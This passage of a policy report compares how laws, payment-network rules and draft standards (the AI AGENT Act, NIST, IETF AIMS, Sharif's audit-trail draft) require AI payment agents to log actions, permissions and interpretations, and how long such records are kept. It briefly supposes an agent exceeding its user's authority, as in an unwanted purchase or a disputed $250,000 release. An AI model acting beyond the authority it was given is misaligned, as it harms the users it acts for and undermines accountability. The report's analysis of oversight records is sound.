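- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce limits that reflect what the user delegated
- preserve records and details of each transaction

These requirements address permission and scope more directly than the securities rules do, but like AP2's mandates, they depend on someone correctly turning the user's words into limits. Goodwin advises providers to go further and keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. It considers a checkbox or a voice prompt insufficient.

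A provider that follows the network's rules can probably avoid the network's fines, but a customer can still sue the provider because the agent exceeded its authority. The rules also wouldn't apply to the $250,000 release if the firm paid by bank transfer.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the US *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill was referred to the Senate's commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026) and is not law. It would give people the right to let an agent act for them on large online platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and their agents would have to follow users' instructions and expectations and keep real-time, auditable records. Users could not waive these duties.

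The bill concerns consumers' agents, so it would cover a buyer's shopping agent but probably not the payments firm's own agent. It also wouldn't specify when an agent legally binds its user or who bears a loss.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would require an agent to record "actions taken on the user's behalf" and show the user these records on request. This duty doesn't mention the user's instruction or the agent's interpretation of it. In Luitel's example of the unwanted shirt, a provider could comply by recording the purchase without keeping the words "do not buy it". Yet the draft also forbids an agent to act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, which nobody could enforce without knowing what the user had said.

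The draft also sets no retention period and lets users have records deleted. Deletion protects privacy, but a user could tell an agent to buy something, have the record deleted and then dispute the charge. Luitel identifies another gap in the introduced bill, which would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. The bill does direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation and keeping auditable records.

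### Standards still in progress

In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where they are easier to control and observe, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now. The payments firm's agent would be in scope, but a stranger's shopping agent visiting the firm's website would not.

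The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a demonstration project is planned, according to the listing for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The result would be a voluntary practice guide for companies.

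The IETF's AIMS draft is more specific. The July version by Kasselman and colleagues requires an audit log to record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and a reference number
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of permission and its cause

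The log has to be tamper-evident, but each organisation sets its own retention period. The list covers the agent and its principal well, but not the recipient or the amount. The draft also leaves out of scope how someone turns a task in ordinary language into the permissions an agent requests. The IETF working group has since replaced the text by Kasselman and colleagues with its own version, so these details may change.

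Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is a competing single-author draft whose March 2026 version was due to expire on 29 September. The draft requires 11 fields in every record, including the agent's identifier and software version, the type of action and the outcome. A record of a decision may also include a confidence score, a reference to the policy and a hash of the agent's reasoning. None of the required or optional fields identifies the user or firm the agent acted for.

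In the draft's worked example, an agent transfers £500. Six linked records show that the agent checked a sanctions list, approved the transfer with a confidence of 0.97 under "payment-policy-v3.2", and called the payment tool. None of them names the recipient in readable form, because the format stores only a hash of the tool's parameters. An investigator could learn who received the money only if the firm had kept the parameters in another system, which the draft permits but does not require. The draft also attributes the AI Act's six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, so its references to the Act are worth checking.

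ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging events in AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. It is meant to give developers a common way to describe logged events. Companies could use it to decide how to meet duties like those in Article 12, but it cannot by itself require them to record who approved a payment.

### How long is long enough?

The AI Act's six-month retention period for logs would often be too short for a payment dispute. In the EU, a customer normally has up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment to the bank, so a firm that deleted its logs after six months could be without them for the last seven. Under Article 4A in the United States, a customer generally has a year from the bank's notice of the payment to object. Claims for breach of contract can come even later, and in England the limit is usually six years.

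The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows firms to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and people can ask for its deletion. It makes exceptions for data that a firm must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The five-year rule for trades therefore overrides a client's request to erase a transaction record, but it doesn't justify keeping everything the agent read.

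Suppose the buyer complains about the $250,000 release and asks the firm to erase the chat. The firm could reasonably refuse to delete the message "I see it has arrived", because the dispute depends on it. It would have a weaker case for keeping an unrelated conversation about the buyer's holiday. A sensible retention policy would keep the evidence for each large payment, the policy version and any approval until the deadline for claims has passed, and delete the rest of the context much sooner.

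Sharif proposes replacing an erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, time and original hash, along with the reason for deletion. Later entries still connect to the chain, but nobody can check the missing content. A firm could misuse this by erasing an embarrassing record and giving privacy as the reason. The firm should therefore also record who requested and who approved each deletion, which the proposed tombstone does not include.

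The table compares the rules and proposals on the five questions about authority. It leaves out NIST's project and ISO/IEC 24970, neither of which yet requires any records.

| Rule or proposal | Which program acted? | Whose permission did it hold? | What did the permission cover? | How did the agent interpret it? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trade reports | Yes, by code | The client or the firm | No | No | Names the firm and the person or algorithm responsible for the decision, but not who bears a loss |
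| EU algorithmic trading records | Yes | Whoever approved a software change | Partly, through the change made | No | No |
| US broker-dealer records | Not necessarily | The customer; marks the firm's own discretion | The terms of the order | Only indirectly, through saved messages | Names the employee responsible for the account |
| US bank transfer records | No | The bank's customer | Any payment instructions | No | No |
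| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Visa's rules | The registered provider | The user | Yes, as limits | No | No |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Yes | The user | Depends on future standards | No | Makes providers answer for breaches of duty, but doesn't allocate losses |
| IETF's AIMS draft | Yes | The user or system, if any | Partly, without recipient or amount | No | No |
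| Sharif's draft | Yes | No | Optional policy reference | Optional hash of the reasoning | No |
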